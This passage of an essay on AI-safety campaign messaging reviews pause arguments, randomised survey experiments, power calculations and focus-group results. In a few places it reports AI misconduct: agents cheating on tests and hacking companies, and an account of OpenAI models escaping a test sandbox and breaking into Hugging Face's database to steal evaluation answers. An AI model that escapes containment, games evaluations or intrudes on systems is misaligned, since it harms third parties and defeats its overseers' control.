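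The objection about rival countries depends on who stops and for how long. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead were eight months and China kept its pace, American companies would still be two months ahead after a six-month pause but four months behind after a one-year pause. So the objection is much weaker against the six-month minimum in the 2023 letter than against an open-ended halt by one country, which is roughly what the November lawsuit would impose on the companies it names.

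PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they want a global halt, and that nobody would win the race because superintelligence would kill whoever built it first. The second point only helps if other governments believe it. A Chinese official who expects superintelligence to obey its makers would see an American halt as an opportunity. Advocates of a halt therefore have to persuade foreign governments as well as voters at home, and a slogan designed for American voters may not help much abroad.

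### Credibility and friends inside the companies

People who warn of catastrophe lose credibility each year that it doesn't happen. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to stop at GPT-4, and the public has now used far stronger models for years. Anyone who remembers the letter could reasonably conclude that its signatories set the limit too low.

If the chance of extinction is 10% over a decade, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three years is about 97%, so surviving them is hardly evidence against the estimate. But listeners seldom keep track of probabilities, and they can fairly ask what would count against the estimate. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that rogue agents could take over the entire internet as soon as six months later. He said only that it could happen, but his critics will probably bring up the warning in March 2027.

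Some of the earlier warnings have come true on a smaller scale. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state legislators describe agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, and call this "a warning shot". Campaigners who predicted specific behaviour of this kind gained credibility, presumably more than those who gave a date for the end of the world.

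Three years of calls for a pause evidently didn't silence sympathetic people inside the companies, though some also worry that a hard demand will drive them away. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

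The employees' statement still gives the worry some support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It might have attracted far fewer names if it had. Tegmark says that someone at a top company told him they would sign the 2025 statement if they didn't fear for their career. He now offers to hold such signatures until an agreed number of colleagues have signed. Insiders apparently tolerate a campaign for a halt, but many won't put their names to it.

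### When people predict that a campaign will backfire

Critics of hopeful messages and of warnings often predict that a campaign will backfire. A satirical post takes this reasoning to its extreme and proposes that PauseAI and e/acc switch sides. The post argues that disasters decide public opinion, which in turn decides policy. Its examples are Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which held nuclear power back for decades. It concludes that accelerationists should demand strict safety rules now, to prevent an accident that would turn everyone against AI, and that people who want a pause should let companies be reckless, because small safety improvements only smooth the way to catastrophe.

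Each step in the joke sounds plausible, but to act on its advice, a pause campaigner would have to be confident that the accident would be large enough to frighten the public and small enough to survive, that people would blame AI in general and not one careless company, and that governments would respond with the right law. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the plan would work one time in eight, and people would get hurt whether or not it worked. One reader pointed out that the famous nuclear accidents all happened in peaceful uses of the technology. An AI race between rival states may resemble the nuclear arms race more than the building of power stations.

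The July break-ins were a mild real-life version of the accident in the joke. They led to petitions, promises from executives and a voluntary pact at the White House. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), Congress still hadn't regulated the technology when the non-profits sued in November. The non-profits opened their complaint with the break-ins and used them to support a specific demand, which they could hardly have done if they had spent the previous months publicly supporting the companies.

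Some predictions of backfire deserve more respect because they describe a mechanism that people can check. Elmore feared that Donald Trump would one day say he wanted to "Pause AI" and that his opponents would then immediately reject the phrase. Trump instead called the fear of catastrophe a hoax, so the danger now is that his supporters will reject the phrase. Pollsters can watch for this by asking Republicans and Democrats about the same demand several times a year. If Republican support falls after a burst of campaigning while support for the same policy under another name holds steady, the campaign has probably damaged its own slogan.

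## Randomised experiments on how AI is described

Most arguments for hopeful messages or for warnings depend on guesses about how listeners will react. Researchers can check some of these guesses by randomly assigning people to read different texts about AI and then asking them all the same questions. In the experiments so far, warnings have usually raised support for regulating AI, while praise for AI has lowered it slightly or made no clear difference. But nearly all the hopeful texts praised the technology rather than presenting safety as the way to a good future.

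### What random assignment adds

Suppose people who have read about AI and extinction support a pause more than people who haven't. The reading may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it. If a researcher instead tosses a coin for each of 2,000 people to decide who reads a warning about extinction, the two groups will contain roughly equal numbers of parents, programmers, Republicans and pessimists, and will also be similar in ways nobody measured. If support for a pause then differs between the groups by more than chance can explain, the warning caused the difference.

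A comparison group also controls for outside events. If an AI company has a serious accident during the survey, people in both groups hear about it. A survey that questions people before and after a message can't separate the message's effect from the accident's unless a similar group goes without the message.

Random assignment can show that a text as a whole had an effect, but not which part of it caused the effect. Survey respondents are also paid to read texts that a voter might skip, so the same words on a leaflet would probably have less effect.

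### The smallest effect a study can find

Even when a fair coin decides which of two groups each person joins, the groups will differ a little by luck. With 1,000 people in each and support near 50%, the typical size of a chance gap, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here the gap has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points.

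A message that raised support by 4.4 points would pass this test only about half the time, because chance would put the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 6.3 points.

| People in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
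| 20 | 44 points |
| 250 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 2,500 | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Many political messages shift opinion by only a few points, so small studies will usually miss their effects. Researchers plan to put 250 people in each main group of *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that Cornell University's ethics office approved in June 2026. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the trial would miss a five-point effect about four times in five.

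A much smaller pair of experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, tested whether thought exercises could increase support for international cooperation on AI. In one, participants kept considering who they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, until most concluded that nobody qualified. Neither exercise changed attitudes significantly, but with about 20 people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Support also had little room to grow, because average agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a 7-point scale.

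### What praise for AI does to support for rules

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one text attributed the claim to a scientist and the other to the news media. The fifth group read nothing.

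Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The positive texts raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. The positive texts also raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 41.7 in the group that read nothing, and was 4.2 points lower after the positive texts and 5.4 points higher after the negative ones. Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation in their abstract as an effect of positive messages, but the fall could easily be chance. If the positive texts had no effect, chance would still produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The data fit reasonably well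 with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1.

The result also depends somewhat on which participants the researchers counted. Before collecting data, they preregistered a plan to exclude anyone who couldn't name the study's two topics at the end. They then noticed that people who had read nothing made different mistakes from people who had read a text, so the exclusions would have made the groups less comparable. They relaxed the rule and kept 111 more people. Under the original plan, the positive text credited to the news media did significantly lower support for regulation.

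The evidence for a difference between praise and warning is stronger. Support for regulation was almost 10 points higher after the negative texts than after the positive ones, and a gap that large would very rarely occur by chance. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference, but both are fairly neutral sources. An AI company's chief executive or a researcher who had just resigned might have had more effect. Brodeur and colleagues didn't question people again later, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

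This result is close to a direct warning against leading with hope, but the subject was narrow. People who learn that AI saves energy have a sensible reason to want fewer environmental rules for AI companies. Hearing that AI could cure cancer wouldn't necessarily make them care less about losing control of it. The positive texts also praised AI without mentioning safety.

Jobs are closer to most voters' concerns. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 3,300 read no statement. The rest, about 2,700 per group, read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse working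 conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined both forecasts and both promises. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably absorbed it better than they would a real speech.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, about 60% as much as the pessimistic one. This should encourage campaigners who want to mix hope with warning.

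The results on action are less encouraging. Battiston and colleagues offered people three petitions on Change.org: one in favour of AI, one for protecting workers and one balanced. In the group that read nothing, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points, mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the one for protecting workers. The balanced statement reduced it by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement, which had done most to increase support for intervention, made no significant difference. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement each signatory had read.

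Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences. But with roughly 750 people in each group, a difference had to be about 7 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would probably have missed an effect half the size of the original, so the effects may have shrunk without disappearing.

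Another experiment, from May 2024, used mock news articles of a little over 400 words. In the positive article, AI improved medical diagnosis, made work more efficient, helped the police recognise faces and tailored lessons to each child. The negative article covered the same subjects, warning for instance that students might no longer learn to write. About 3,000 Americans took part, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On 7-point scales, the positive article added 0.40 points to people's belief that AI would do good, and the negative one subtracted 0.80. The negative article also added 0.21 points to the importance people gave to federal regulation. The positive article had no detectable effect on that measure, although the researchers had predicted a decrease.

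The size of those changes is uncertain, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so its impatient members stayed in. If impatient people hold different views about AI, some of the measured difference comes from who remained in each group. The researchers also asked their questions only once.

| Experiment | Measure of support for rules | After praise | After a warning |
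|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Scale from −100 to 100 | −4.2, possibly chance | +5.4 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Share wanting politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Mock news articles | Scale from 1 to 7 | No detectable change | +0.21 |

Campaigners who praise AI should therefore expect support for regulation to fall slightly or stay the same, while those who warn about AI should expect it to rise somewhat. But the optimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment also called for policies that promote AI, and readers may have been responding to that demand rather than to the optimism. The result could have been different if the politician had promised new jobs and then called for strict safety laws.

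Length probably matters too. In an earlier experiment, some people read a single sentence about AI's promise, others read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and a third group read neither. Support for developing AI was 58% among those who read neither, 59% among those who read about its promise and 55% among those who read the warning. A slogan such as "hum/acc" is even shorter, so it may not be enough to change people's minds.

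### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Campaigners also have to decide which danger to name. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the AI ethicists' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its three preregistered experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

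One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

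The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. This would normally count as significant, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three or four of those tests would pass the 5% threshold by luck even if none of the effects were real. Adjusting for this left the result just short of significance. The larger third experiment found a slight rise that chance could easily explain,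 so the fall in the second was probably luck.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave two questions open. They can't show how long the effects lasted, because nobody took part in more than one experiment. They also can't show what happens in institutions. A reader can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but newspapers with limited front-page space and regulators with limited budgets may have to choose between them.

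These findings remove one objection to naming extinction, but they don't show that it's the best danger to name. Even after reading headlines about existential risk, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, though they rated their impact about equally. The headlines contained no demands, so people might react differently to a demand to halt AI.

### Expert agreement, definitions and policies

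Another way to persuade people is to tell them that scientists agree. Under the "gateway belief" model, learning of a scientific consensus changes people's own beliefs and feelings, which makes them more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies this model to AI that benefits society in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, and this perception was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope, more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

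The effect on support was indirect. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by 20 points, and support rises by 0.1 points for each point of perceived agreement. The indirect effect is then 2 points. Random assignment establishes cause only for the first step, from the message to hope or perceived agreement, because the researchers didn't assign people a level of either. Someone who already liked AI research might be quicker to believe that scientists agree about it.

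The message worked more through hope among people who believed that scientists work together effectively, and more through beliefs about AI among people who doubted it. A safety campaign could test the same approach with the opposite message, for example by reporting how many AI researchers think extinction is a serious possibility. Evidence from climate change suggests that the effects may be modest. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus greatly reduced misperceptions of what scientists think. It increased belief in climate change and worry about it only slightly, and did not directly increase support for public action.

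The definition of AI can also change how dangerous it seems. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they heard this. The institute welcomes this reaction because it wants people to think about biased data and the humans who choose it, but someone calling for a halt would see it as a setback.

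FrameWorks Institute observed the reassurance in focus groups and in interviews before and after the message, without a comparison group. It also ran randomised survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, but the messages in those were about bias. An explanation of how people build and run AI made participants less likely to think that AI can function without humans. Most had little experience of chatbots at the time, and none had heard of AI agents breaking into companies' systems, so the same explanation might be less convincing now.

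Researchers can also keep the message constant and vary the policy. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

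People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The other two choices made only about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where the estimate also favoured safety but could have been due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg gave each participant a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, so they didn't test hopeful messages or warnings. But their result suggests that a safety campaign doesn't have to persuade most people. It may gain more by making those who already agree care enough to act, which Battiston and colleagues' statements failed to do.

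### The comparison nobody has made

No published randomised trial seems to have compared a safety-minded positive vision with a demand to stop. The closest is an experiment with 1,200 Americans on the tone of warnings about AI and existential risk. It compared people who read a fearful, hopeful or mixed appeal with a control group. All three appeals raised people's estimates of the danger, the fearful one most. All three also increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

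Both camps could cite this experiment, because its results fit the idea that hopeful messages suit a call for regulation and fearful ones suit a call to stop. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 300 people. On a yes-or-no question, groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hope and fear only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. The ranking of hope above fear is therefore less reliable than the finding that both beat the control. The hopeful message also seems to have been mainly that regulation could avert the danger, and a message about cured diseases and more free time might have a different effect.

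Other studies come close to comparing warnings with a safety-minded vision. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read either an ordinary news article about AI or a passage about technological danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. This compares warnings with one another. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, tested both a pro-safety script and a techno-optimistic one, but it used focus groups and did not include a safety-minded vision.

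To fill the gap, researchers could show every participant the same demand from the same spokesperson, for example that no company should train a more powerful model until safety tests for it exist. They would randomly assign participants, with equal probability, to read the demand alone, with a description of a good future, with a warning about extinction, or with both.

| | No future described | Good future described |
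|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | Demand alone | Demand and vision |
| **Warning** | Demand and warning | Demand, vision and warning |

Neutral sentences about how a bill becomes law could keep the texts equally long. A fifth group would read about something unrelated. Without this group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the demand itself had backfired.

With 2,500 people in each of the four main groups, the researchers could compare the 5,000 who read about a good future with the 5,000 who didn't, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points. To have the same chance when comparing a vision directly with a warning, they would need a difference of 4.0 points. They could also test whether a vision helps more when it accompanies a warning, but the difference would have to be about 5.6 points, because that estimate combines the chance errors of all four groups.

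A single pair of texts would be a poor test, since one might be better written. Supporters of each approach could write ten passages, and a computer could pick one at random for each reader. For people who read both a vision and a warning, the order should also be random. Supporters of positive visions usually want to describe the good future first and then the danger, so their advice is partly about order.

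The questions afterwards should cover beliefs, support for the law and how high AI ranks among other issues, and they should offer realistic alternatives. In a poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters would ban a local data centre that had no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. A message might likewise raise support for a halt when the only alternative is doing nothing, but not when people can choose compulsory testing.

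To measure action, the researchers could give each group its own link for writing to a legislator and count the letters sent through each. If 3% of one group and 4% of another wrote, the researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so this part of the experiment would need a bigger sample than the rest.

They should also question everyone again after two months. Battiston and colleagues got answers from only about 26% of their participants the second time. At that rate, the four main groups would shrink to about 650 people each, and the difference between the vision and warning groups would have to be nearly 8 points to be detectable, so it would be worth paying people well to come back.

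Finally, a random half of the participants should also read an opponent's reply, such as the argument that a pause would give China the lead, because voters seldom hear a political message without a rebuttal. A positive vision might persuade more people than a warning when nobody disputes it, but lose that advantage once an opponent says that only faster AI can deliver the cures it promises. A warning might be weakened just as much once an opponent calls it a hoax.

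## Message rankings and focus groups

Campaigners who can't afford large randomised trials often ask people to rank messages, or watch their reactions as they listen to a script. These methods are quick and can compare many wordings at once, but they record what people think of a message, which may differ from how it affects them. In the studies below, people initially responded worse to warnings about extinction than to warnings about familiar harms. Promises about what AI will do for everyone also lost appeal.

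### Eighteen warnings in order

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). People see a small set of messages, pick the most and least compelling, then repeat this with another set. This forces them to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly everything high marks.

The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random, so a message appeared about 3,540 times on average.

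The simplest MaxDiff score subtracts "least" picks from "most" picks and divides by the number of showings. Suppose people saw a message 3,540 times and picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600)/3,540, or about +17 on a scale from −100 to 100. If everyone picked at random, each message would get about 885 picks of each kind and score close to zero. With this many showings, luck would usually move a score by only a point or two, so the survey was large enough to rank the messages fairly reliably.

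Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last. Among the messages about jobs and children, those that stated a risk did better than those that told a story or appealed to what other people think.

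Results varied somewhat within themes. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. Since each theme had only three messages, a single badly written one could change the order of the themes. The children's messages were the most consistent.

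Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but their detailed results are less uniform. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, while the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

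### What last place means

The paper concludes that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but a ranking can't establish that. Every question adds one "most" pick and one "least" pick, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero however good or bad the messages are. Even if every message could draw large crowds to a protest, several would still have negative scores.

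The gaps between scores can also mislead. Suppose a message about jobs, shown alone, raises support for a law by 8 points, and a message about extinction raises it by 6. If people can reliably sense which is stronger, they will choose the jobs message nearly every time the two appear together. The ranking will then show a large gap, even though the messages differ in persuasiveness by only 2 points. The randomised experiments described earlier found that warnings about existential risk change what people believe, even though those warnings may rank below others.

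A message can also score zero because, say, 1,300 picks went for it and 1,300 against it, or because hardly anyone picked it. A party trying to win a general election might not mind which, but a small campaign looking for volunteers would much prefer the divisive message, since it needs a few thousand people who care a great deal and it can accept annoying others.

The format probably favoured familiar dangers. The researchers sensibly kept the messages about equally long, but everyone already knows what losing a job means, while many people need superintelligence explained to them. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence, which has room for much more explanation than a slogan. The figure is rough because it relies on readers' own reports of how much their concern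 had changed.

People also may not know what would make them act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people offered to sign a petition than signed one. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but saw keeping them as their own responsibility, which they would meet by retraining, and rarely connected the threat to politics. So the jobs theme, which won the ranking, may be a poor way to get people to write to Congress.

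Two other figures in the same paper fit poorly with the ranking. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, while various polls put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. The questions differed, so the three-point gap means little. But the dangers at the top and bottom of the ranking seem to worry similar numbers of people, even though people disagree about which deserves a petition.

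All six themes in the ranking were dangers, with no demands among them, so the ranking can't show whether the movement should lead with a positive vision or a call to stop.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI's risks. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All three organisations have some stake in the idea that public campaigns about AI can work. The authors have less obvious reason to want extinction to rank last, because they take that danger seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They plan to address that danger indirectly. Anger over chatbots and children could produce laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that this anger could equally produce an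 age limit for chatbots and nothing more.

### Fear of death, or disbelief

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails. First, according to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so play down or reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Third, people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

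Avoidance of death is a poor explanation for their own results. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten the listener's life, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. When the focus groups discussed children, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. The children's theme still came second, even though it brought such painful deaths to mind.

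The point about growth is true, but it doesn't explain why the jobs messages did very well. If some ability doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, while someone who extends the first six months in a straight line will expect it to grow only elevenfold. That person will find stories of a sudden AI takeover absurd, but they should also underestimate how quickly AI could take over office work.

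The self-reference effect is the best of the three explanations, but it has to be interpreted broadly. Many of the people over 65 who responded strongly to messages about jobs must have already retired, and people without children ranked the children's theme second. In Britain, parents of children under 18 were slightly less likely than other adults to be concerned about AI's threat to children (38% to 41%), according to *What the UK public thinks about AI* (2026), a report by the research groups Diffusion and CPS Insights. A message's appeal seems to depend on whether people can picture the victim, who may be a grandchild or a stranger in the news.

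A more mundane explanation is that people don't believe AI could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* raised the possibility that some people didn't find the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war credible, though the data couldn't settle it. Campaigners should stop mentioning extinction if people can't bear to think about it, but should bring better evidence if people simply doubt it.

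### The Hugging Face story

Some evidence on this came from two rounds of dial tests that Engagious ran on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows researchers which sentences gain or lose them. Engagious is better known for the monthly focus groups with swing voters that it runs with Axios and the research company Sago, described in Sago's *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025).

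The Engagious summary doesn't give the client's name or the number of participants. Its main finding is that there is a compelling case for safety guardrails, so the client presumably wanted one. Focus groups usually have about ten members, and if these were typical, a handful of people could have changed any of the findings.

The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. The first-round scripts cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, perhaps because they disliked the messengers or suspected their motives. The essay *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* argues that when AI companies talk about risk at all, they do so to satisfy regulators and reassure partners.

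Then the full story came out about a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing its most powerful models when they got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They went into Hugging Face's database and ran tens of thousands of automated actions on their own to steal the answers to an evaluation, according to a summary of Fortune's reporting in MF Strategies' *The Impact*.

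For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of this incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people who would have dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible. They started mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

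That is roughly what one would expect if the obstacle were disbelief. If it were fear of death, a vivid example of a machine escaping human control should have made people more defensive.

This is thin evidence, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't recognise in themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The news changed between the rounds too. Any of these could have contributed, and a fair test would have shown the two scripts to separate groups at the same time, one script with the executives and the other with Hugging Face. The story will also surprise fewer people now, because the September resignations and declarations made AI danger national news a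 few weeks later.

One result from the first round deserves more attention than it may get. Participants supported all six of the policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies were:

- government testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
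- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

A campaign for an agenda like this may not need to convince anyone about extinction. But none of the six would stop a company from training its next model. A campaign to stop that training would presumably need to convince people about extinction, since little else would justify stopping.

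Conservatives accepted these measures grudgingly, and liked them better when they were presented individually than as "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that rules would bind the United States but not China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is fairly close to what PauseAI wants. Liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

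Engagious also tested a techno-optimist script, written as the opposing case, with promises of rapid gains in health and longevity, more food and a stronger economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims. They doubted that AI would solve the energy problem it creates, and they didn't want it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children.

This result does not show that positive visions fail, because the script argued against safety rules and a firm that writes both sides of a debate may not write them equally well. But some visions from the safety side contain the same promises. Rudolf and Florence's future includes a personal tutor for everyone and an end to involuntary death, and the people in these groups would probably have turned their dials down at both.

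### Five messages in Britain

The British researchers tried dial testing on a much larger scale. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for them between November 27 and December 19, 2025, giving an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting. Everyone listened to recordings of five messages in random order and, at least once every two seconds, moved a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Afterwards they gave each message a considered score. The researchers also sorted people into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The most worried group, which they call Alarmed Populists, makes up about a fifth of the public.

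| Message | What it asked for | Live score after ten seconds, everyone | Considered score, most worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 84 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 79 |
| Workers | A say for workers and unions | 61.9 | 79 |
| Long-term risk | Human control of AI, with safeguards built now | 53.9 | 77 |
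| Innovation and growth | A pro-innovation approach with clear, risk-based rules | 62.5 | 61 |

The hopeful message about growth had the best start, and the warning about runaway AI had the worst. By the end of the recordings, the gap had narrowed to 68.7 against 66.1. After people had time to think, the growth message fell to 67.1, below the warning and the lowest considered score of the five messages. AI enthusiasts liked the growth message more on reflection, while the most worried people liked it less. The copyright message came first with 75.4. Its best moment was the line "that's not progress; it's robbery", which raised the live score by 11.6 points in eight seconds.

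*What the UK public thinks about AI* attributes these results to the messages' structure. The best messages named someone responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy, while "hope without accountability" didn't last. This is a reasonable guess from five messages, but the messages also differed in topic and in what they asked for. People who gave the copyright message a high score may just have thought that artists should get paid. The growth message combined hope with a light approach to regulation, so a hopeful message that demanded strict safety rules might have kept its early lead.

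The report's advice is more favorable to hopeful messages than its scores suggest. It advises campaigners to begin with a positive vision based on shared values, then name a villain, then describe what should happen instead. Every message except the growth one followed some version of this plan, and all four beat the growth message on reflection. The British results are therefore evidence against using hope alone, but they are compatible with combining hope and a named opponent. They can't show that the hopeful parts helped, because the researchers didn't test the same messages without them.

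An uplifting opening can also put some people off. The workers message began patriotically and gained 12 points in ten seconds. In later focus groups, several professionals disliked its picture of the British worker, and one political historian thought the right-wing party Reform would use the same framing better. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested keeping the substance but dropping the flag, and naming people in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

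Dial scores are hard to interpret because a slider can't separate disbelief in a message from dismay at what it describes, and a good warning should cause plenty of dismay. Two groups moved their sliders below 50 at the line "global corporations want to replace British workers with AI" in the workers message. The researchers took this as dislike of the prospect, with the message working as intended. When the average for the long-term warning dipped to 49.7 just after it ended, they took it as a drift towards disagreement. Either interpretation could be right in either case.

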